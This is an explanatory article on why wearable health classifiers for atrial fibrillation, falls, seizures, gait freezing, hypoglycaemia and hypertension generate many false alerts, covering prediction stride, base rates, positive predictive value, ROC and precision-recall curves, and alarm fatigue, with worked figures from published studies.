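# Why Accurate Wearable Classifiers Produce Many False Alerts, and How Those Alerts Cause Alarm Fatigue

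## How a wearable turns a continuous signal into an alert

A wearable health monitor is a device, usually a watch, wristband or small sensor on the body, that records body signals or movement during daily life and runs software to detect medical events such as irregular heart rhythms, falls and epileptic seizures. When the software finds a likely event, it can alert the wearer, a relative, a clinic or a monitoring service. Many of these alerts are false, even when the classifier (the program that sorts pieces of signal into "event" and "no event") sorts more than 90% of the pieces correctly.

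Atrial fibrillation (AF) detection is a good example of how a wearable turns a continuous signal into an alert. In AF, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, which raises the risk of stroke, and many people who have it feel no symptoms. In *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*, Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues (2022) tested Fitbit's AF detector on 455,699 adults in the United States and described most of the steps from the wrist sensor's signal to the alert.

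### From the wrist to the message

In the Apple Watch, green LEDs shine into the skin, and light-sensitive diodes beside them detect the light that returns (Apple, 2020). Blood absorbs green light, so the reading rises and falls with each pulse. This technique is called photoplethysmography, or PPG. The software uses the PPG signal to calculate the time between heartbeats. A plot of those intervals over a minute or more, called a tachogram, shows whether the pulse is regular.

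A second sensor, the accelerometer, measures movement. Movement shifts the optical sensor against the skin. The resulting disturbance overlaps the frequencies of the pulse, so a simple filter often fails to remove it (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026, *From Biosignals to Bedside*). Fitbit's software therefore analysed the pulse only while the accelerometer showed that the wearer was stationary. Apple likewise takes a reading only when the wearer is still enough.

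Both are signal-quality filters, which discard stretches of signal too poor to judge. This filtering reduces coverage. Participants in the Fitbit study wore their devices for a median of 23 hours a day. During a later week when some of them also wore an ECG patch, which records the heart's electrical activity, a median of only 8 hours a day of Fitbit data was fit for analysis, most of it from sleep. Other filters grade each recording. In *Accuracy of a Standalone Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm*, the software could not classify 182 of 719 one-minute PPG recordings (25%) from a Fitbit watch because of their quality. It detected 95% of the AF in the recordings it could read, and 71% when the unreadable ones are counted as misses. Oloko-Oba and colleagues also warn that simple artefact detectors sometimes reject real AF as corrupted data.

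The software then divides the remaining signal into short segments, which are classified one at a time. Fitbit's segments were five minutes long, and its classifier labeled each one irregular or not irregular.

Most classifiers first produce a score, typically between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns the score into a label, positive above it and negative below. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more events. Apple's classifier is proprietary, so this step is easier to see in research on fall detection, which relies mainly on the accelerometer. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) ran several classifiers on recordings of real falls from a sensor worn on the lower back. The best, QUANT, detected 75% of the falls at a threshold of 0.5, with 0.35 false alarms per hour, or about one every three hours. Lowering the same classifier's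 threshold to 0.07 raised detection to 94% and false alarms to 3.4 per hour.

After the classifier labels each segment, a notification rule uses many of those labels to decide whether to send an alert, meaning a message that reaches a person. Fitbit's rule required 11 irregular segments in a row. Apple's, as described in 2020, required five irregular tachograms out of six within 48 hours. The fall detector merged positive stretches less than 60 seconds apart into a single alarm, on the reasoning that a monitoring service receiving several alerts within a minute experiences them as one event.

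When Fitbit's rule fired, the participant received a notification in the app and an invitation to a video appointment with a doctor. The notification could arrive quite late because the algorithm ran on a central server after the device had synced through a phone. Of the 4,728 people notified, 2,422 were notified because of data from the 30 days before they joined the study. This delay is acceptable when screening for a long-term condition, but an alert that late is useless to someone lying on the floor after a fall. A fall detector therefore has much less time to collect evidence before it sends an alert.

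### Segment length and stride

Two settings determine how the software divides the signal into segments. Segment length is the duration of each segment, and stride is the time from the start of one segment to the start of the next. When the stride is shorter than the segment length, neighbouring segments overlap.

Fitbit's five-minute segments began every two and a half minutes, so each shared half its signal with the next. An irregular rhythm had to last 30 minutes before Fitbit's rule could trigger an alert, because the first segment covered five minutes and each of the ten that followed added two and a half.

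The number of predictions in an hour of usable signal depends only on the stride, and equals 3,600 divided by the stride in seconds. Fitbit's stride of 150 seconds gives 24. Aderinola and colleagues tried segments of 3, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, all with a one-second stride, so each length gives 3,600 predictions an hour. Neighbouring 60-second segments share 59 seconds of signal, so one awkward movement can appear in dozens of segments, and the labels on those segments are far from independent.

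Designers accept this because overlapping segments let the device update its answer more often. A device that used 60-second segments end to end could update only once a minute, and it might not detect an event that began near the end of one segment until the next was complete. Overlap also repeats computation, which drains the battery.

Stride can also be much longer than the segment, which leaves gaps where a short episode of AF can begin and end. The Apple Watch used in the Apple Heart Study, a trial with more than 400,000 participants, analysed one minute of PPG every two hours, then every 15 minutes after an irregular result. Sampling this way saves energy and computing power, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*.

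### Four outcomes, and the measures that come from them

Comparing a classifier's label with the truth, which for AF usually means an ECG read by a cardiologist, gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is an event that the classifier flagged. A false positive is a flag with no event. A false negative is an event that the classifier missed, and a true negative is an uneventful segment that it did not flag. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 segments.

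| | AF present | AF absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: AF | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
| Label: no AF | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier detects: 80 / 100, or 80%.
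- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 855 / 900, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is one minus specificity, the share of non-cases wrongly flagged: 45 / 900, or 5%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flags that are true: 80 / 125, or 64%.
- The base rate is how common the event is among the units being judged: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to quote and to misread. A program that labelled every segment "no AF" would have an accuracy of 90% on this table without detecting anything. PPV is closest to what the recipient of an alert wants to know, but it depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. The software that could not read a quarter of its recordings had a PPV of 99% on the rest, but half of those readable recordings came from people in AF at the time, so the same figure is unlikely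 among people who are mostly well.

The word "rate" is also ambiguous. A false positive rate of 5% means that 5% of decisions about non-cases are wrongly positive, regardless of how much time those decisions cover, whereas a false alert rate is the number of false alerts per hour, day or year of wear.

Researchers use the same measures for decisions about segments, alerts and whole people, so it also matters which kind of decision a rate describes. In an exploratory analysis, Lubitz and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 1.5% for Fitbit's detector, counted per person over roughly a week of ECG monitoring. Eleven people received a detection although the patch report showed no AF. If 1.5% of segments had been wrong instead, a healthy wearer with eight usable hours of signal would have received about three false labels a day.

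### Why an accurate model can still make many false predictions

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* that researchers normally cut the signal into segments and report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity per segment. A wearable, however, keeps making predictions for as long as someone wears it. With segments of around 30 seconds, it often makes hundreds of predictions an hour, so even a model with more than 90% accuracy can produce what they call "massive false predictions".

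Ding and colleagues make an argument about evaluation and report no experiment on this point, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. A device that labels 30-second segments makes 120 predictions an hour without overlap and 240 with 50% overlap. If one label in ten is wrong, it makes 12 to 24 errors an hour. Ding and colleagues concluded that developers have to combine segment labels before notifying anyone, and evaluate the combined result as well as the segments.

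Three quantities get mixed up in discussions of this problem:

- Predictions per hour depend on the stride and on how much signal passes the quality filter.
- False segment labels per hour depend on the number of predictions about uneventful signal and on the false positive rate.
- False alerts per hour depend on all of that, on how the false labels fall in time, and on the notification rule.

The fall detectors show how much the three can differ. ResNet, a deep neural network, raised 1.1 false alarms per hour at a threshold of 0.5. Aderinola and colleagues counted about six false segment labels for each of those alarms, which implies roughly seven false labels an hour out of 3,600 predictions. QUANT produced close to one false label per false alarm. These rates come from about 40 hours of signal, in 20-minute recordings that each contain a fall, and might differ in an ordinary week. Still,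 segment accuracy alone would not have been enough to work out either detector's false alarm rate.

The gap between the number of labels and the number of alerts is wider for Fitbit. If participants typically had eight hours of usable data a day, the classifier produced about 190 labels a day for each participant, or about 23,000 over the median 122 days of monitoring. Only 1% of participants received a notification.

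Making predictions more often does not guarantee more alerts. *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation* (Aguilar, Macle and colleagues, 2025) simulated what different watch algorithms would have detected in continuous recordings from heart monitors implanted in 346 patients. Fitbit's algorithm, which checks every two and a half minutes, found 64% of the patients whose arrhythmia had returned. Apple's, which starts from one check every two hours, found 71%. The simulation assumed that Apple's algorithm needs three positive checks in five, a looser rule than the five in six that Apple described in 2020, so the real gap may be smaller or absent. But it is clear enough that Fitbit's requirement of 11 irregular segments in a row outweighed its far more frequent checks.

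### Alarm fatigue

False alerts matter partly because they can cause alarm fatigue, a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that were false or needed no action. The term comes from hospital monitoring, where alerts are called alarms. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), from the body that accredits most American hospitals, used it in a warning about the constant beeping of ventilators, blood pressure monitors and ECG machines.

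Alarm fatigue has no single agreed definition. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* reports that the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses treats it as a kind of sensory overload that leaves clinicians desensitised and more likely to miss alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* aimed to produce a harmonised definition, but this was difficult because many publications described the term only loosely or not at all. Most descriptions still involved too many alarms, followed by a delayed or inadequate response, distrust of the system, or staff switching alarms off.

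Nearly all of this concerns nurses and doctors on wards full of equipment. Ding and colleagues apply the term to wearables, where the person receiving the alert is often the patient, alone at home with no bedside monitor to check it against.

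## How prediction frequency multiplies false positives

The device described earlier labels 30-second segments end to end and gets one in ten wrong, so it makes 12 errors an hour. On a day without events, all of those errors are false positives, and they add up to 288. If the same classifier ran once a second with the same error rate, it would make 360 false positives an hour.

### Counting false labels

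The general formula is:

false labels per hour = (3,600 / stride in seconds) × (share of segments without the event) × (false positive rate)

When an event is rare, the share of segments without it is so close to one that it barely affects the number of false labels. A wearer who spends 1% of the day in AF gets 99% as many false labels as a wearer who never has it. Sensitivity has no effect on this count, so a classifier that misses half of all events can produce just as many false labels as one that misses none.

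The table gives false labels per hour, with the daily total in brackets, for a wearer who has no events and whose signal is usable all day.

| Stride | Predictions per hour | False positive rate 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,600 | 360 (8,640) | 180 (4,320) | 36 (864) | 3.6 (86) |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 72 (1,728) | 36 (864) | 7.2 (173) | 0.72 (17) |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 12 (288) | 6 (144) | 1.2 (29) | 0.12 (2.9) |
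| 5 minutes | 12 | 1.2 (29) | 0.6 (14) | 0.12 (2.9) | 0.012 (0.29) |

A more accurate classifier can produce more false positives than a less accurate one if it predicts more often. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate that predicts every second produces three times as many false positives as one with a 1% rate that predicts every 30 seconds.

A classifier that makes hundreds of predictions an hour, as Ding and colleagues describe, does not necessarily make hundreds of false ones. A classifier that uses 30-second segments without overlap makes 120 predictions an hour, so it can make at most 120 errors. At a false positive rate of 10%, a classifier produces 100 false positives an hour if it makes a prediction every 3.6 seconds. At 1%, it would have to make one about every third of a second. Classifiers can produce hundreds of false positives an hour if they run about once a second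 and mislabel 5–10% of uneventful segments, or if they are more accurate but run faster still. These figures count false labels, not alerts.

Some real systems are in this range. In *Towards Context-Aware Clinical Motion Understanding in Daily Living at Home*, Stefanova, Lamsal and colleagues (2026) tried to detect freezing of gait, a Parkinson's symptom in which a person suddenly cannot step effectively despite trying to. Thirteen people wore motion sensors on the pelvis, shins and feet while doing everyday tasks at home. The software classified a two-second segment every half second, or 7,200 an hour. The two neural networks trained from scratch had false positive rates of 7.2% and 5.8%. Participants were frozen 7% of the time, so these rates imply roughly 400 to 500 false labels an hour. This is an extrapolation, because the whole dataset lasted under three hours and many of the tasks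 took place where participants said they often froze.

The wrist-worn gait recognition system in *StrikeWatch* (2025) has an even shorter interval between predictions. Its model must finish each prediction within an eighth of a second, before the next segment is due. At that rate, it makes 28,800 predictions an hour, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean 288 false labels an hour.

AF features on consumer watches make predictions much less often. In its heart study, the Apple Watch started from 12 readings a day, while Huawei's device, in a similar study, took one every ten minutes, or 144 a day. With a false positive rate of 10% per reading, a healthy wearer would get about one false label a day on Apple's schedule and 14 on Huawei's. These products send few false notifications partly because they measure the pulse infrequently.

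### A running example

The examples from here on use a hypothetical detector that classifies a segment every second with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Because the two are equal, its accuracy is 90% no matter how common the event is.

The detector makes 86,400 predictions a day. On a day without events, 8,640 of them are false positives, an average of one every ten seconds. In practice, false positives come in runs, but this doesn't change the daily total. If the wearer has a one-minute episode, the detector correctly labels about 54 of its 60 segments. It also produces more than 8,600 false positives that day, so the PPV is very low.

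These figures are not unfairly pessimistic. The freezing-of-gait networks had somewhat better specificity, 93–94%, but their sensitivity was only 37–49%.

### How specific a classifier has to be

The formula also works in reverse. Given a number of false labels that a wearer could tolerate per day, the specificity required is:

required specificity = 1 − (false labels allowed per day / uneventful predictions per day)

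The usual limit for seizure detectors is one false alarm a day, according to *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices* (Ingolfsson, Benatti and colleagues, 2024). If every false label became an alarm, a device with a 30-second stride could make only one error in its 2,880 daily predictions, which requires a specificity of about 99.965%. A one-second stride produces 86,400 predictions a day and requires 99.9988%, while a five-minute stride requires only 99.65%. To meet the limit through accuracy alone, the running example would have to eliminate all but one of its 8,640 daily errors.

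Researchers often report specificity to one decimal place, which is too coarse for estimating false positives per day. A reported 99.9% could be anything from 99.85% to 99.95%. With a one-second stride, a classifier would produce about 130 false positives a day at the low end of that range and 43 at the high end.

Ingolfsson and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to published seizure detectors that use the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They calculated 9 false positives an hour for a detector with 99.5% specificity and two-second segments, and 52 for one with 95.66% specificity and three-second segments. They divided 3,600 seconds by the segment length to get the number of segments in an hour, which underestimates the false positives if segments overlap.

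Their own detector reached a specificity of 99.90% on recordings from 23 patients, with the segment length tuned to each patient. It still averaged 0.65 false positives an hour, or about 16 a day. Sixteen of the 23 patients had none, so all the false positives came from the other seven.

A test also has to run long enough to measure errors this rare. The fall detectors' false alarm rates come from about 40 hours of recordings. In that time, a detector at the limit of one false alarm a day would produce one or two, and a detector that made two a day would produce three or four. That difference is too small to tell the detectors apart reliably.

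### Judging every heartbeat

A heart that beats 70 times a minute beats about 100,000 times a day, so a classifier that judges each beat makes predictions slightly more often than the running example. In *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, Boulanger (2026) built one that labels each beat normal or abnormal from ECG and accelerometer data.

On clean recordings from a standard research database, the network wrongly flagged 8 of 8,780 normal beats, a false positive rate of 0.09%. At 100,000 beats a day, that would be about 90 false labels a day. Boulanger then took a version trained on artificially noisy signals and, without retraining it, ran it on recordings of 20 healthy volunteers who rested, greeted people, gestured, walked and ran. All had a normal heart rhythm throughout, so every abnormal label was an error.

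| Activity | ECG alone | ECG and accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Walking, before running | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Running | 36.2% | 10.4% |
| Average of all six activities | 14.0% | 4.7% |

Multiplying the averages by 100,000 beats gives about 4,700 false labels a day with the accelerometer and 14,000 without it.

The percentages were measured, but the daily totals are rough extrapolations. Each activity lasted only a minute or two, and the average gives running the same weight as rest, which doesn't reflect how most people spend their days. Boulanger also estimated a more ordinary mix of 70% sedentary or light activity, 25% moderate and 5% vigorous, which lowered the rate to 3.2% and the total to 3,200. A day spent entirely at rest would give 900. Boulanger calls all of these false alarms, but each is a label on a single beat. Boulanger estimates, without experimental evidence,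 that requiring several abnormal beats in a row, muting alerts during heavy movement and grouping the less urgent ones would leave fewer than 50 alerts a day.

Still, the increase from 0.09% to 4.7% is about fiftyfold, which is hard to dismiss. The people, the equipment and the amount of movement all changed at once, and the network had trained on simulated accelerometer data, so it is unclear how much each of these factors contributed. But putting the clean-data specificity into the formula gives about 90 errors a day, while the volunteers' recordings suggest thousands.

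### Why designers predict so often

A longer stride would remove most of these errors and save battery. Designers have good reasons not to use one.

Some events are very short. In the recordings of Stefanova and colleagues, the median freezing episode lasted 0.9 seconds. A device that sampled one second in every 30 would miss nearly all of these episodes, and a device that analyzed continuous 30-second segments would have to detect a typical episode from 3% of the segment.

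Predicting more often also gives earlier warning. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, give the example of a hospital system that forecasts the next 24 hours once a day, at midnight. It can give at most one minute's warning of an event at 12:01 a.m. They add that frequent predictions are more likely to catch fleeting signals, such as a short spell of AF after heart surgery, which might be useful to a learning system. However, they note that more frequent predictions may also mean more frequent alarms.

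Short segments also provide more training examples. Boulanger's main database holds 48 half-hour recordings, which yield 109,912 separate beats but would yield only 288 five-minute segments. The gain in information is much smaller than the gain in examples, because one patient's beats look alike. Boulanger therefore kept each patient's beats entirely within either the training set or the test set, since the network could otherwise score well by memorising patients.

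A detector can check often and still give its classifier fewer chances to be wrong if it screens out most segments first. Aderinola and colleagues used a one-second stride, which produces 3,600 segments per hour, but they let the classifier score a segment only if the acceleration exceeded 1.4 g at the point where an impact would be. Every other segment scored zero. Someone asleep or reading would rarely pass that check, so the classifier makes far fewer than 3,600 decisions per hour. This works for falls because they cause a sharp spike in acceleration, and it would be much harder to do for AF.

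### What a longer segment gains and loses

The stride alone sets the number of predictions, so a longer segment with the same stride can reduce false positives only by making each prediction more accurate. When segments do not overlap, a longer segment also means a longer stride, so it both reduces the number of predictions and can make each one more accurate.

Very short segments lose information. In *AnomaSense* (2026), a study of recognising everyday activities from motion and sound, shortening segments from one second to half a second lowered average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points with motion sensors and 7.2 points with audio. This was a single comparison from an earlier training run, but the paper's explanation for the audio result, that a shorter segment more often ends before the sound arrives, is plausible.

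Ingolfsson and colleagues varied the segment length for seizure detection and reported both accuracy and false positives per hour, which few studies do. Using a separate model for each of the 23 patients, they got 99.87% specificity and 4.67 false positives per hour with one-second segments, and 99.91% and 0.83 with four-second segments. Specificity barely changed, but false positives fell by more than 80%, mostly because the classifier made a quarter as many predictions. Sensitivity was about the same, at 62% and 64%. With eight-second segments, sensitivity dropped to 56% and false positives rose to 1.40 per hour. The classifier made half as many predictions as with four-second segments, but its false positive rate per segment more than tripled.

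In a second, smaller set of recordings, from six hospital patients, eight-second segments had slightly lower specificity than four-second ones (99.86% against 99.91%) but produced fewer false positives per hour (0.62 against 0.80). Choosing the segment length by specificity would therefore have led to more false positives per hour. The uncertainty around all these averages is wide, in several cases about as large as the averages themselves, so the best length is not settled. The best length also differed between patients.

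Väliaho, Lipponen and colleagues (2022) better isolated the effect of time-frame length for AF in *Continuous 24-h Photoplethysmogram Monitoring Enables Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*. They used a wristband to record up to 24 hours of PPG from 173 hospital patients, 76 with AF and 97 with a normal rhythm, and simulated alarms afterwards. The time-frames lasted from 10 to 60 minutes but always moved forward one minute at a time, so the number of decisions stayed the same.

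| Time-frame | Specificity, by time | Patients without AF who had a false alarm (of 97) | Hourly sensitivity of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98.2% | 18 | 73.8% |
| 20 minutes | 98.4% | 10 | 69.1% |
| 30 minutes | 98.6% | 3 | 66.0% |
| 60 minutes | 98.7% | 1 | 62.1% |

The 60-minute setting looks only marginally better than the 10-minute setting by time alone, but almost one in five patients had a false alarm at 10 minutes and only one of the 97 did at 60. That one patient had 19 false alarms. Multiplying patients by their average number of alarms gives about 63 false alarms at 10 minutes and 19 at 60, a smaller improvement than the patient count suggests.

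But sensitivity fell by nearly 12 points. It would probably have fallen further if the data had included more short episodes, as only 11 of the 76 AF patients had AF that came and went. An alarm required that more than 40% of the one-minute samples in a time-frame were usable and that more than 85% of the usable samples looked like AF. Some of the benefit therefore came from combining many labels, as a notification rule does.

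Long segments work less well for brief events, but they can look better on some metrics. Stefanova and colleagues compared segments of 2, 3 and 10 seconds. With a general-purpose model for sensor data, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, rose from 38.7 at two seconds to 42.4 at ten. But the model became worse at distinguishing segments with freezing from those without. Its AUROC, the probability in percent that a randomly chosen freezing segment scores higher than a randomly chosen segment without freezing, fell from 82.9 to 71.6.

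The F1 score probably rose because the team counted a segment as freezing if it contained at least half a second of freezing. A ten-second segment meets that condition more often than a shorter one, which raises the base rate and makes a high PPV easier to get. The team did not report false positive rates for the longer segments, so it is unclear whether a wearer would have had fewer false labels.

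The fall detection results support the same conclusion. Each fall segment in that study contained one second of falling, one second of impact and then the aftermath, which made up 58 seconds of a 60-second segment. All five classifiers did best with 3- or 10-second segments, and the repeated false labels that some of them produced occurred mainly with 30- and 60-second segments. However, Aderinola and colleagues averaged their hourly false alarm rates over all four lengths, so it is unknown how much the long segments contributed.

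## How rare events make most alerts false

The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on the event's base rate. When an event is rare enough, most alerts are false even if the classifier is very good. Predicting more often doesn't change the PPV, because it multiplies true and false positives by the same factor.

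### Working out the PPV

Suppose the example classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, processes 1,000 segments, half of which contain the event. It flags 450 of the 500 segments with the event and 50 of the 500 without it. Of its 500 flags, 450 are true, so its PPV is 90%.

Now suppose only 40 of the 1,000 segments contain the event. The detector flags 36 of those 40 and 96 of the other 960, so the PPV is 36 out of 132, or 27%. The detector hasn't changed, but there are fewer events to detect and more uneventful segments that can trigger false alerts.

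The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The base rate is the probability that a segment contains the event before the detector judges it, and the PPV is that probability after the detector flags it.

The rule is easier to use with odds:

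odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the detector flags a segment with the event than one without it. In the running example it is 90% / 10%, or 9. When an event is rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the PPV is roughly nine times the base rate.

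The table shows the PPV for a detector with 90% sensitivity at three levels of specificity.

| Base rate | Specificity 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 4% | 27% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 0.07% (one minute a day) | 0.6% | 5.9% | 38% |

The bottom row shows the running example on a day with a single one-minute event. The classifier makes about 54 true flags and 8,634 false ones, or about 160 false flags for every true one.

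Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 60 event segments would still have a PPV of only 0.7%. Cutting only the false positive rate, from 10% to 1%, would raise the PPV almost tenfold, to 5.9%. For half of the flags to be true, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.94%.

### Why accuracy is uninformative here

On that same day, the detector's accuracy is still 90%. A useless program that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 60 of the 86,400 segments, so its accuracy would be 99.93%, almost ten percentage points higher than the detector's.

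Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate. If events take up one minute a day, sensitivity has a weight of 0.07% and specificity has a weight of 99.93%. The detector could miss every event and lose only about 0.06 percentage points of accuracy.

The problem also occurs at less extreme base rates. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two invented datasets of 20 cases each, one with ten positives and one with five. The classifier had 60% sensitivity and specificity on both, so its accuracy was also 60%, but its PPV was 60% with ten positives and 33% with five.

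### What a good ROC curve can leave out

Because a threshold is adjustable, researchers often judge a classifier across all possible thresholds, usually with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. The AUROC, used earlier to compare freezing-of-gait models, is the area under this curve, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

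Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate, so a classifier has the same expected curve whether the event fills half of the segments or one in 1,440. This makes the curve convenient for comparing classifiers, but the curve alone does not determine the PPV. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) similarly notes that, in medical screening, an AUROC measured on a chosen sample of patients and healthy people does not determine the PPV or the workload when a whole population uses the test.

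A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity instead. Its baseline is the PPV of a classifier that guesses at random, which equals the base rate. The baseline is 0.5 on a balanced dataset and 0.0007 in the running example.

The running example shows how much the two curves can differ. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for segments with the event as for segments without it. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity then has an AUROC of about 0.965, which most papers would call excellent. But raising the threshold until half of its flags are true would cut its sensitivity to about 11%. On a ROC plot ten centimetres wide, every threshold that makes at least half the flags true lies within a hundredth of a millimetre of the left edge.

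Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that precision-recall plots are better for imbalanced data, in which one class is much rarer than the other. That advice has become standard, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is not generally superior when events are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often made this claim of superiority without a citation, or credited it to papers that did not argue for it.

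McDermott and colleagues base their argument on ranking mistakes, in which a classifier gives a segment without the event a slightly higher score than a segment with it. Correcting any such mistake raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more when the mistake is among the highest scores. This is because the AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of all segments that score above it, and few segments score above a high threshold. McDermott and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the two measures should depend on which errors do more harm. The AUPRC is a sensible measure when false alarms do more harm, because mistakes at high scores then matter most. When misses do more harm, mistakes at low scores matter more, however rare the event is.

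They also found a fairness problem with AUPRC. In a simulation of two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing improvements by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate. In a more realistic version of the simulation, AUROC fell for the group with the lower base rate. A team that chose an AF detector by AUPRC alone could therefore improve it for older wearers, who have more AF, at the expense of younger ones.

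This is a good argument against treating the AUPRC as the better summary in general. The AUROC is still a poor guide to how many alerts will be true, because that number depends on the base rate and on the threshold the device uses.

### Forecasting low blood sugar during Ramadan

Even if a detector makes only one prediction an hour, most of its alerts can be false. In *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting*, Alkhateeb, AlSaad and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, in people with type 1 diabetes. These people depend on insulin, and fasting from dawn to sunset raises their risk of hypoglycaemia. Severe episodes can lead to seizures, coma or death.

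The 33 participants, all adults in Qatar, wore a glucose sensor and a Huawei wristband during Ramadan 2023 and the month after. Every hour, a neural network used the previous 36 hours of data to estimate whether glucose would fall to 70 mg/dL or below in the next hour. Glucose fell that low in about 4% of hours.

The team tested the network on 3,638 hours of data from people who were not in its training data. The network had an AUROC of 0.867 and caught 77% of the hypoglycaemic hours, but only 14% of the hours it flagged were hypoglycaemic (a PPV of 0.14). The four outcomes in the table are calculated from the published counts and the sensitivity.

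| | Hypoglycaemia in the next hour | No hypoglycaemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 102 | 616 | 718 |
| No alert | 31 | 2,889 | 2,920 |
| Total | 133 | 3,505 | 3,638 |

The test hours add up to about 152 days of wear, so the network would send 4.7 alerts a day, of which 4.1 would be false and 0.7 true. It would send a false alert about every six hours, day and night, and miss an hour of hypoglycaemia about every five days. Alkhateeb and colleagues report 77% accuracy for this setting, although their counts imply about 82%. Both are well below the 96.3% that a program would get by never alerting.

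The study also compared many versions of the network, and AUROC predicted their PPVs poorly. One version had an AUROC of 0.874 and an AUPRC of 0.222, while the version in the table had almost the same AUROC but an AUPRC of 0.341. The version with the highest AUROC, 0.915, still produced about four false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 0.40.

Alkhateeb and colleagues attribute the low PPV to the rarity of hypoglycaemia rather than a weakness in the model. Bayes' rule partly supports this explanation. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the network would have a PPV of about 81% if half of all hours were hypoglycaemic. When the researchers tested on a balanced subset, the AUPRC rose above 0.86 for every type of network.

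But rarity alone does not determine how many alerts are false. A version with extra information about the time of day and the fasting schedule had a specificity of 98.7%, and 54% of its alerts were true. It would send a false alert only about once every three days. However, it caught 41% of the hypoglycaemic hours instead of 77%, and its accuracy was 96.6%, barely better than never alerting. This version did best on the test data but was not the one selected on the validation data, so its results may be a little optimistic.

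### One hypertension alert, different ages

Apple's hypertension feature, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in September 2025, is less specific than the glucose network just described, but most of its alerts are true, mainly because hypertension has a higher base rate.

Apple (2025) tested the feature on people with no previous diagnosis of high blood pressure, who wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. Of the 1,863 people with enough data, 585 had hypertension, defined as an average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. The watch notified 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It also notified 99 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, which makes its specificity 92.3%. The PPV was 241 out of 340, or 71%. The *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, reports 243 true notifications and 100 false ones,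 with almost the same PPV.

For each of these decisions, the feature averages many short PPG readings from one person over 30 days. Hypertension is common and usually lasts for years, so 31% of the participants had it, whereas a one-minute event takes up 0.07% of a day's segments.

The participants were not a random sample of the public. In February 2026, Jordana Cohen and colleagues published an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* that applied the same sensitivity and specificity to a national health survey. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, the analysis covered 3,983 people who represented 127 million American adults eligible for the feature. The overall PPV was 69.1%. At that sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about 30% of those adults had undiagnosed hypertension.

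The PPV varied widely between groups, as University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* reports.

| Group | Probability of hypertension before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible adults | about 30% | 69% | 21% |
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

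*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the algorithm's positive likelihood ratio as 5.35, so an alert multiplies anyone's odds of hypertension by 5.35. This raises a 25-year-old's odds from about 1:6 to near even, and a 65-year-old's from near even to about 4:1.

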